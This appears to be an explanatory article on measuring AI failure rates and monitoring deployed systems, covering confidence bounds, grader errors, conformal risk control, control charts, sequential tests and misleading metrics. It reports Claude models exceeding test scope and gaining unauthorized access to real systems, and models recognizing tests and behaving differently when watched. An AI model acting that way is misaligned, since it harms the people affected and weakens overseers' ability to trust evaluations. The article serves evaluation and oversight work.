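One example is enough to show that a system breaks a per-action rule, but a rate has to be estimated from a sample, which leaves a margin of error. If a developer tests 100 answers and finds none harmful, the true rate could still be 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time passes 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time. A large enough sample can support the claim that the rate is below a limit above zero, though no number of clean tests can prove that a system never breaks a rule.

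### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who sees no failures can ask how large p could be before a clean result had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

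p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.1%, and about 3 million support a limit of one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A system whose true rate is above the limit will pass the whole series less than 5% of the time. The chance that a system that passes is within the limit also depends on how plausible a low rate was beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

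A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes all 3,000 tests only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its rate must be about 0.0017%. The developer can allow some failures by running more tests, since one failure in about 4,700 tests or two in about 6,300 also support a limit of 0.1%. But the developer must choose the number of tests in advance, because extending the series after each failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Repeated checks after release raise the same problem.

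### Intervals when some tests fail

When some tests fail, the exact binomial interval gives the range of failure rates compatible with the number of failures. If k tests fail, the lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The interval applies only to this test, in which the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses for general release.

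For a limit, only the upper end of the interval matters, so the developer can put the whole 5% on that side. After testing its assistant on 1,000 harmless requests, the bank can conclude that the refusal rate is below 1% only if the assistant refused four or fewer. With five refusals, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the upper bound is just over 1%.

### Tests that resemble each other

These formulas assume independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 30 prompts and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If all the versions of a prompt pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 independent tests. If none fail, the results support an upper limit on the failure rate of just under 10%, not 0.1%.

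Tests that are only partly alike also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. A standard approximation from survey statistics is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.1%.

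### Errors by the grader

People can't read millions of answers, so developers often use another model to grade them. If the failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
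| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The grader reports a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and only 8% of its flags are correct. If the developer knows the grader's error rates, the true rate is

(flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate),

which here is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.1%. But the correction is extremely sensitive. A developer who believes that the false positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1% gets 0.21%, and one who believes it is 1.1% gets a negative number.

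Having people check the 1,089 flagged answers would remove the false positives but wouldn't find the ten harmful answers the grader missed. If a grader catches only a fraction s of failures, finding none in n tests supports a limit of 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. At s = 0.5, the developer needs twice as many tests to support the same limit.

Estimating s is hard when there are few known failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and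 no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that catches only 48% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident. Dividing four by the 481 million transcripts doesn't give a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of the internet access that made such an incident possible.

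### Tests that differ from real use

A sample measures the failure rate for the population it comes from. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of requests about inheritance and 0.01% of all other requests. If inheritance requests make up 1% of the tests but 10% of what customers ask, the assistant's overall failure rate is about 0.03% in testing and 0.21% in use.

If the developer knows the real shares, it can weight the results to match them. But a set of 3,000 tests would contain only about 30 on inheritance, and the assistant would pass all 30 more than half the time. Reweighting can't reveal failures that didn't occur in the tests, so the developer also needs more tests on inheritance.

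*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) suggests drawing tests from past usage or a small trial release. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't account for later changes, such as attackers adapting to the model or users trying it in new settings. A developer could also choose a favorable test population on purpose.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, even if the prompts match real ones in every measured respect. Anthropic looks for this by having an investigator examine a model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that recognizing the test appears to have influenced a specific choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,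 compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Which tests a model recognizes matters more than what share it recognizes. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a random 43% of them. Then 3,000 clean tests count as only 1,710, and the upper bound rises only from 0.1% to 0.18%. But if the model recognizes every test that offers a chance to do serious harm, no number of clean tests limits how often it would do such harm in real use. Discarding the recognized tests doesn't help, because the remaining ones offer no chance to do serious harm.

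A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse than in real use, if it thinks its actions have no consequences. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

It can also be hard to tell whether a newer model is safer or just better at recognizing tests. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree on whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Running more of the same tests can't settle this. Testers would have to vary how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the temptation the same, then compare the failure rates.

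### Estimating rates too small to sample

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by using risky inputs more often than users send them and giving each result on those inputs less weight. If users send a kind of input with probability u and the tester uses it with probability t, each failure on it counts as u/t failures.

For example, suppose a model fails only on one type of request, which makes up one in 100,000 requests, and fails on 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who devotes 500 of 1,000 tests to that type will see about 50 failures. The tester weights each failure by the type's share of all requests divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The weighted failures add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives one in a million. The tester can therefore estimate the rate without running millions of tests.

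Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that importance sampling will probably give an estimate of zero if the inputs that trigger a failure are hard to find. They propose fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculating the probability of failure under that distribution, which doesn't require an example of the failure.

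Their first method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different samples. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 1,000 inputs. In 10,000 samples, each will appear about ten times, but the two probably won't appear together. Recombining the parts gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 would cause a failure, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

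The estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. If their unusual values tend to occur together, the true rate is higher than the estimate, and if they never do, the true rate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias in the method and studies outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Both studies concern the chance that a model outputs one particular token, which is much simpler than a harmful plan or conversation.

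### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test set. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. This is more informative than a single answer because it distinguishes a query that produces the behavior once in 100 tries from one that does so once in a billion.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For the highest scores in many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to a larger number of queries.

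For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the group becomes ten times smaller. If the pattern continues, the top 0.01% will reach 10⁻², the top 0.001% will reach 10⁻¹, and the riskiest query in a million will elicit the behavior about 32% of the time. A developer could forecast this serious failure by testing 1,000 queries, even if those queries almost never caused it.

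In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Converting their average errors from a logarithmic scale gives these typical factors:

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
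|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

For the riskiest query, the method based on the ten highest scores came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated that value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

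Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

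Forecasts that are typically off by a factor of 20 or 50 can warn a developer about a danger that ordinary tests would miss, but they can't establish that a rate is below a strict limit. The method also gives no confidence interval, and Jones and colleagues note that it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. They extrapolated to sets at most 1,000 times larger and assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution.

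### Conformal risk control

A developer can also adjust a safeguard until the expected loss is within a limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a way to do this using a calibration set, which is a set of cases kept out of training.

Suppose the bank adds a filter that scores each draft answer for risk and withholds the riskiest ones. Let λ be the filter's strictness and Lᵢ(λ) the loss on case i, which is 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise. With n calibration cases, a maximum loss of B and a limit of α, the developer picks the least strict λ for which

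(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 cases, at most nine harmful answers may get through the filter if the limit is 1%, and none if it is 0.1%. For a limit of one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 cases, unless the filter is so strict that harm is impossible.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. It requires exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026), an application to automatically generated control programs, defines as the joint distribution staying the same however the cases are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this. The proof has three steps:

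1. Add the next case to the calibration set, and find the least strict setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α.
3. The developer doesn't know the next case's loss, so the formula assumes the maximum, B. This can only make the filter stricter, and a stricter filter never increases the loss.

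Step 3 fails if a stricter setting can cause harm, for example if the assistant replaces withheld answers with backup answers that are sometimes worse. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but may make the filter stricter than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that no single case has much influence on the result. Using losses that only fall as strictness rises is one way to ensure stability.

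*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so a particular calibration set can produce a filter that exceeds the limit. In the example with 999 cases and a limit of 1%, about 46% of calibration sets do so if the limit determines the cut-off and no two risk scores are equal, and about 7% lead to a true rate above 1.5%. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the particular filter it deploys needs a stricter test, such as the binomial bound.

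Like other limits on an average, this one can also hide a much higher failure rate for a small group of customers.

Exchangeability fails when customers change what they ask or attackers learn to get past the filter. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proposes a version of conformal risk control for data that aren't exchangeable. Without such an adjustment, the guarantee doesn't apply to the changed population, however large the calibration set was.

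### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also make claims about risk that no single sample can test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the claim about misalignment with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behavior.

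These lines of evidence can share a weakness, because a model that recognizes tests could look safe in the assessment, and earlier models could have looked safe for the same reason. The report lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already raised this concern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened it. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated AI research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate.

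METR's October review of the August report reached a similarly mixed conclusion about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

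The doubt about detection is the same problem as not knowing the grader's s. A clean result is evidence of low risk only to the extent that a dangerous model would be less likely to produce one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument without testing its models. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text before publication.

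An argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited has to be made again for each stronger model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

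## How is a deployed system watched for a change in its behavior?

Tests before release may not describe how a system behaves later, because users ask for different things, developers update the model, and the documents and tools it relies on change. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating this as a problem of statistical process control, which factories have used for about a century. The method tests whether the system's behavior has changed, so it needs a record of how the system normally behaves.

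### Control limits and specification limits

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the control chart in 1924, according to SAS's *Uses of Shewhart Charts*. He distinguished between common and special causes of variation. Common causes are always present and make a measurement vary a little from day to day. A special cause is something new, such as a worn tool in a factory or a faulty update to a model.

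The chart has a center line at the process's average and, usually, control limits three standard deviations above and below it. The standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their average. JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* reports that Shewhart found three standard deviations to be a good balance between detecting real changes and avoiding false alarms.

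Control limits come from the process's own data and describe how it behaves, whereas a customer, a regulator or the operator sets specification limits to define what is acceptable. A process can therefore be stable but unacceptable. If an assistant breaks a content policy in 0.5% of its answers every day and the specification allows 0.3%, the control chart will not signal even though the assistant fails its specification. If the specification allows 1% and the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, the chart will signal even though the assistant still complies.

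### A control chart for a violation rate

Suppose an operator samples 10,000 of the assistant's answers each day and the violation rate is normally 0.5%. The expected count is 50 violations, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7.05. The control limits are therefore 28.8 and 71.2, so the chart signals at 72 or more violations and at 28 or fewer. A very low count may mean that the grader has stopped working.

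An unchanged system triggers an alarm on about 0.25% of days under the exact binomial distribution, or once every 407 days on average. If the rate rises to 0.7%, the chance of an alarm is 42% each day, and the first alarm comes after 2.4 days on average. If the rate rises to only 0.55%, the daily chance is 1.6% and the average wait is 64 days.

A small rise in the violation rate shows up sooner as a pattern across days than as a single day outside the limits. At a rate of 0.55%, about 72% of days have more than 50 violations, compared with 46% at the normal rate. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a process can be out of control even when every point is within the limits. If 25 points in a row fall above the center line and the next five fall below it, something has probably changed.

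These limits assume that the underlying rate is the same every day. Suppose it is 0.6% on half of all days and 0.4% on the others, because users send different requests at different times. The average is still 0.5%, but the chart would give a false alarm about every 20 days. The operator could keep separate charts for the two kinds of day, or calculate the limits from the observed variation between days.

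### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses the information that the ordinary chart discards. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Let Xₜ be the number of violations on day t. To look for a rise from 50 to 55 a day, the operator starts with S₀ = 0 and calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 50 − 2.5).

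Each day, the operator takes the day's count, subtracts the normal count and half of the rise to be detected, and adds the result to a running sum. The sum tends to fall by 2.5 a day at the normal rate and to rise by 2.5 a day at 0.55%. If the sum would fall below zero, the operator resets it to zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a negative sum only means that recent data look normal, so resetting it lets the chart start from zero when a change begins.

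Suppose the first four counts are 58, 49, 61 and 54. None is close to 72, but the sum is 5.5 after the first count, falls to 2, and then rises to 10.5 and 12. With an alarm threshold of 40, the CUSUM gives false alarms about as often as the ordinary chart. The table compares the average number of days until an alarm. The CUSUM averages come from a standard approximation.

| Violation rate | Ordinary chart | CUSUM |
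|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no change) | 407 | about 420 |
| 0.55% | 64 | about 15 |
| 0.7% | 2.4 | about 3 |

If the assistant gives a million answers a day, a rise to 0.55% means 500 extra violations daily. About 32,000 extra violations accumulate before the ordinary chart signals a change, compared with 7,500 for the CUSUM. The ordinary chart detects the large rise slightly sooner, so operators often run both.

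### Checking every day

A control chart keeps producing false alarms at a low rate for as long as it runs. An auditor who wants to claim that a system has changed needs a stronger guarantee, which ordinary statistical tests don't provide when repeated. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

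Sequential tests are valid however often the auditor checks. Many of them use e-values, which are numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The auditor multiplies successive e-values and raises an alarm if the product ever reaches 20.

The product is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the system has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's average wealth can't exceed 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a gambler who stopped there more often would average more than 1. By this result, called Ville's inequality, an auditor who raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, even when checking after every answer.

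To test for a rise from 0.5% to 0.55%, the auditor can multiply the wealth by 0.0055/0.005, or 1.1, after each violation, and by 0.9945/0.995, or about 0.9995, after each acceptable answer. At a rate of 0.5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. A day with 55 violations multiplies the wealth by about 1.28, so if the rate is 0.55% from the start, the test raises an alarm after about two weeks.

This test is slow to detect a change that comes late. A day with 50 violations multiplies the wealth by 0.79, so after 100 normal days almost none is left. If the rate then rises to 0.55%, the wealth takes about 110 more days to recover and trigger an alarm. The auditor can avoid this delay by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The logarithm of the wealth is then almost exactly the CUSUM above. Resetting replaces the 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm with a limit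 on how often false alarms occur.

The answers don't have to be independent, as long as each e-value averages at most 1 given everything that came before. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) relies on this to check a text token by token for a watermark, a hidden statistical sign that a model wrote it.

Some detectors are designed to limit how often they give false alarms, but that guarantee depends on an accurate description of normal behavior. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran such detectors on real streams of forecasts, and they gave an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper concludes that changing the detector doesn't help when the data break its assumptions, and it recommends publishing how often a detector gives an alarm on clean data.

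Defining normal more narrowly can prevent some false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict loan defaults. Its test takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks only which loans defaulted. It therefore raises an alarm when a model gets worse at telling risky loans from safe ones, but not when a recession increases defaults across all loans.

### Monitors for fairness

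A fairness monitor estimates the gap between groups while a system makes decisions but, unlike a shield, does not change those decisions. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that give a new estimate and a margin of error after each decision, without access to the model's internals.

A pointwise monitor has a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, while a uniform monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, a monitor can meet the pointwise standard and still be certain to be wrong at some point.

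The uniform guarantee requires more data than the pointwise one. Suppose an auditor wants to know the difference between two groups' approval rates to within five percentage points. The paper's formulas give a requirement of about 2,950 applicants from each group for a pointwise monitor and about 15,300 for a uniform one.

Both figures assume that the monitor can fully observe the system and that the system is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state. Those probabilities must stay fixed over time, and the chain must keep returning to every state. If parts of the state are hidden, such as applicants' credit scores, the system must also have settled into its long-run pattern, and the auditor must know an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to have little effect on the current one.

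That limit can make the guarantee useless in practice. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the safe upper limit was about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps the estimate had nearly settled, but its margin of error still covered every possible value. The monitor would need about a trillion observations to reduce the margin to 0.1, although it was fast enough, averaging 47 microseconds per update. In a smaller example, replacing a limit of 205 steps with a tighter one of 7.45 made the margin about five times narrower.

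An earlier paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* by Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), deals with decisions that change the population. In lending, for example, a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. The monitor estimates the current gap between two groups' average scores. It needs a rule for how each event shifts a group's average, such as that a repayment in a group of N people raises it by 1/N. The monitor gives only the pointwise guarantee.

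In simulations, this monitor's estimates matched the true gap. A simulated bank that maximized its own reward became fairer in the long run than one that enforced equal opportunity in each round of decisions. A monitor that tracked only equal opportunity would not have detected this long-run difference.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, raising an alarm when the observed gap between two groups' rates exceeds a limit the user chooses. The user can write the requirement in one line, restrict it to a recent period, and smooth the rates toward an expected value while data are scarce. Without smoothing, the first two applicants could produce a gap of 100 percentage points. The alarm is based on the observed rates, with no margin of error.

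Researchers used FairMon on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, which the store has to report to a public EU database. Software made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often dropped below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages may explain the differences.

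If few German cases came in each day, some of the dips could be due to chance. The weekend pattern is harder to explain by chance, and a control chart for this process would need different limits for weekends.

### Tests on language models

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the betting method to compare a current model with an earlier, approved version. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates their answers for qualities such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from past scores how to bet on the difference between the two scores. If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy can reliably make money.

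An exact test would flag trivial changes, so Richter and colleagues added a tolerance, ε. The test divides each return by e^ε, and the gambler profits only if the versions differ by more than ε.

Researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts, the exact test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original. False alarms stayed below 5%. Because the old and new versions get the same prompts, the test detects changes in the model but not in what users ask. It also requires the operator to keep the old version running.

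*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test within a single run of an agent. Another model scores each step, and the test divides the likelihood of such scores in runs that fail by their likelihood in runs that succeed. When the ratio is high enough, the operator can stop the run. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

The method sets the threshold from earlier successful runs, which corrects for errors in the estimated ratio. To keep false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 of these runs. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives. On one dataset it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed as long as new successful runs resemble the earlier ones,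 so the operator has to collect fresh runs after changing the agent.

Results with CUSUM charts have been weaker. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether alarms could detect a decline in a model's reasoning during long conversations. The researchers developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 and Gemma 3. A CUSUM chart detected the decline in six of 18 conversations with Llama 3 and one of 18 with Gemma 3. A simple threshold on another score detected 11 with Llama 3 and 16 with Gemma 3, but it also gave false alarms in six and three, respectively, of 12 conversations with no decline.

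In ordinary conversations, the decline started with the first turn. The monitor then has no period of normal behavior to learn from, so its baseline already includes the problem.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar sum to detect when a small model's reasoning isn't making progress, and then has the model try again. This modestly improved results on one set of math problems but not on a harder set. The paper describes its threshold as an empirical setting rather than a guarantee about false alarms, because it calculates the sum from overlapping pieces of the same text.

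These studies support using the betting tests to compare two versions of a model, where the auditor controls the prompts. They give less reason to trust a threshold set on one model and applied to another.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. The possible responses Xie lists are recalibration, switching to a fallback, an audit, human review, and suspending a feature. The right one depends on the cause, which an investigator can narrow down in three steps.

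1. Grade a sample of old answers again. If their violation rate has also risen, the grader has changed and the assistant may be fine.
2. Send last month's prompts to the current system. If it now produces more violations on them, the model or something connected to it has changed.
3. If neither rate has risen, compare recent prompts with older ones. Users may be asking for different things, or someone may have found a way around the safeguards.

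Only the second result is a reason to roll something back. The fault may be in the operator's standing instructions, a document collection or a tool rather than the model, so the operator should keep earlier versions of all of these and restore them one at a time. If the prompts have changed, restoring the old model won't help, because it would probably fail on the new prompts too. The operator then has to add a safeguard or suspend the feature that attracts those prompts.

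The investigator should be able to suspend a feature without the agreement of the team that released it, since that team has a reason to call the alarm false. But many alarms will be false. An operator with 100 independent charts like the one above would get a false alarm about every four days. If each one shut down the assistant, staff would soon raise the thresholds or ignore the alarms.

An automatic response to an alarm can do more harm than the problem itself. In the study of forecast streams, the actions triggered by alarms made the results worse, and the useful part of the system was a more robust way of updating the forecasts. According to the study, none of the detection methods it considered comes with a response whose harm stays limited when the alarm is wrong. Until one does, it is sensible to start with steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as sampling more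 answers or sending some to human reviewers. Exceeding a specification limit justifies stronger action, because the system is then unacceptable whether or not it has changed.

After a model update, the old control limits no longer apply because they describe the previous system. Xie adds that earlier calibration guarantees may also have to be suspended and rebuilt. This would include the guarantee for a filter tuned by conformal risk control. New limits take time to estimate. After five days of 10,000 answers each, the estimated center line would typically be off by about three violations a day, more than half of the small rise the CUSUM is meant to detect.

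Resetting the limits can also hide a deterioration. If an update raises the violation rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, a new chart will have limits of 45 and 95 violations a day, and the new average of 70 will not trigger an alarm. If ten updates each raise the rate by a tenth of its current value, it will reach 1.3% without triggering an alarm on any of the new charts. Letting the limits follow recent data automatically has the same drawback. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations in which fixed limits flag legitimate learning, while moving limits can miss a slow change.

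Before resetting anything, the operator should therefore compare the new version with both the old version and the first approved version, using the same prompts. This comparison can reveal changes that nobody thought to chart. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from two versions and describes a difference between them. A blind test on new answers then checks whether the difference is real, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. If the new version passes, the operator can calculate new control limits from its data. The specification limit stays the same unless whoever is responsible for it changes it.

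## How can a system satisfy the numbers and still behave unacceptably?

Even when no one is dishonest, a developer or auditor can choose which cases to include in a rate, a system can fail in the cases that matter most, and users can go looking for failures.

### Diluting the rate

An assistant that breaks a policy on 50 of 10,000 sensitive requests, such as questions about medication doses, has a violation rate of 0.5%. If its developer also counts 990,000 trivial requests, such as spelling corrections, that the assistant handles properly, the rate falls to 0.005%. The assistant now meets a limit of 0.01%, even though it still breaks the policy on 0.5% of sensitive requests.

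Whether a requirement counts users or messages matters even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025). But only 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT could therefore meet a requirement to handle 99.9% of all messages properly while mishandling every one of these.

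OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. An automated grader rated 91% of the responses as compliant, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI says error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary traffic. If the model did fail on 9% of real messages with suicidal signs, those failures would make up 0.0045% of all messages. Both percentages would be accurate, but only the 9% would show how often the model responds badly to people at risk.

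The remedy is to name the reference population in the requirement before anyone measures the rate, and to publish the number of violations, the number of cases and the percentage. Someone must then identify the sensitive cases. OpenAI notes that when they are this rare, a detector that finds a useful share of them also flags some harmless conversations. Grading the responses is difficult too, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A developer who controls the detector can also lower the rate by classifying difficult requests as ordinary, so an auditor should also check a sample of the cases the developer left out.

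### Subgroups hidden by fair totals

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black people with white people, may find no gap even if the system treats combinations of these groups, such as Black women, unequally. This can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard training methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in a 2019 follow-up study, common methods for making models fairer often satisfied the constraint for each attribute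 but substantially violated it for combinations.

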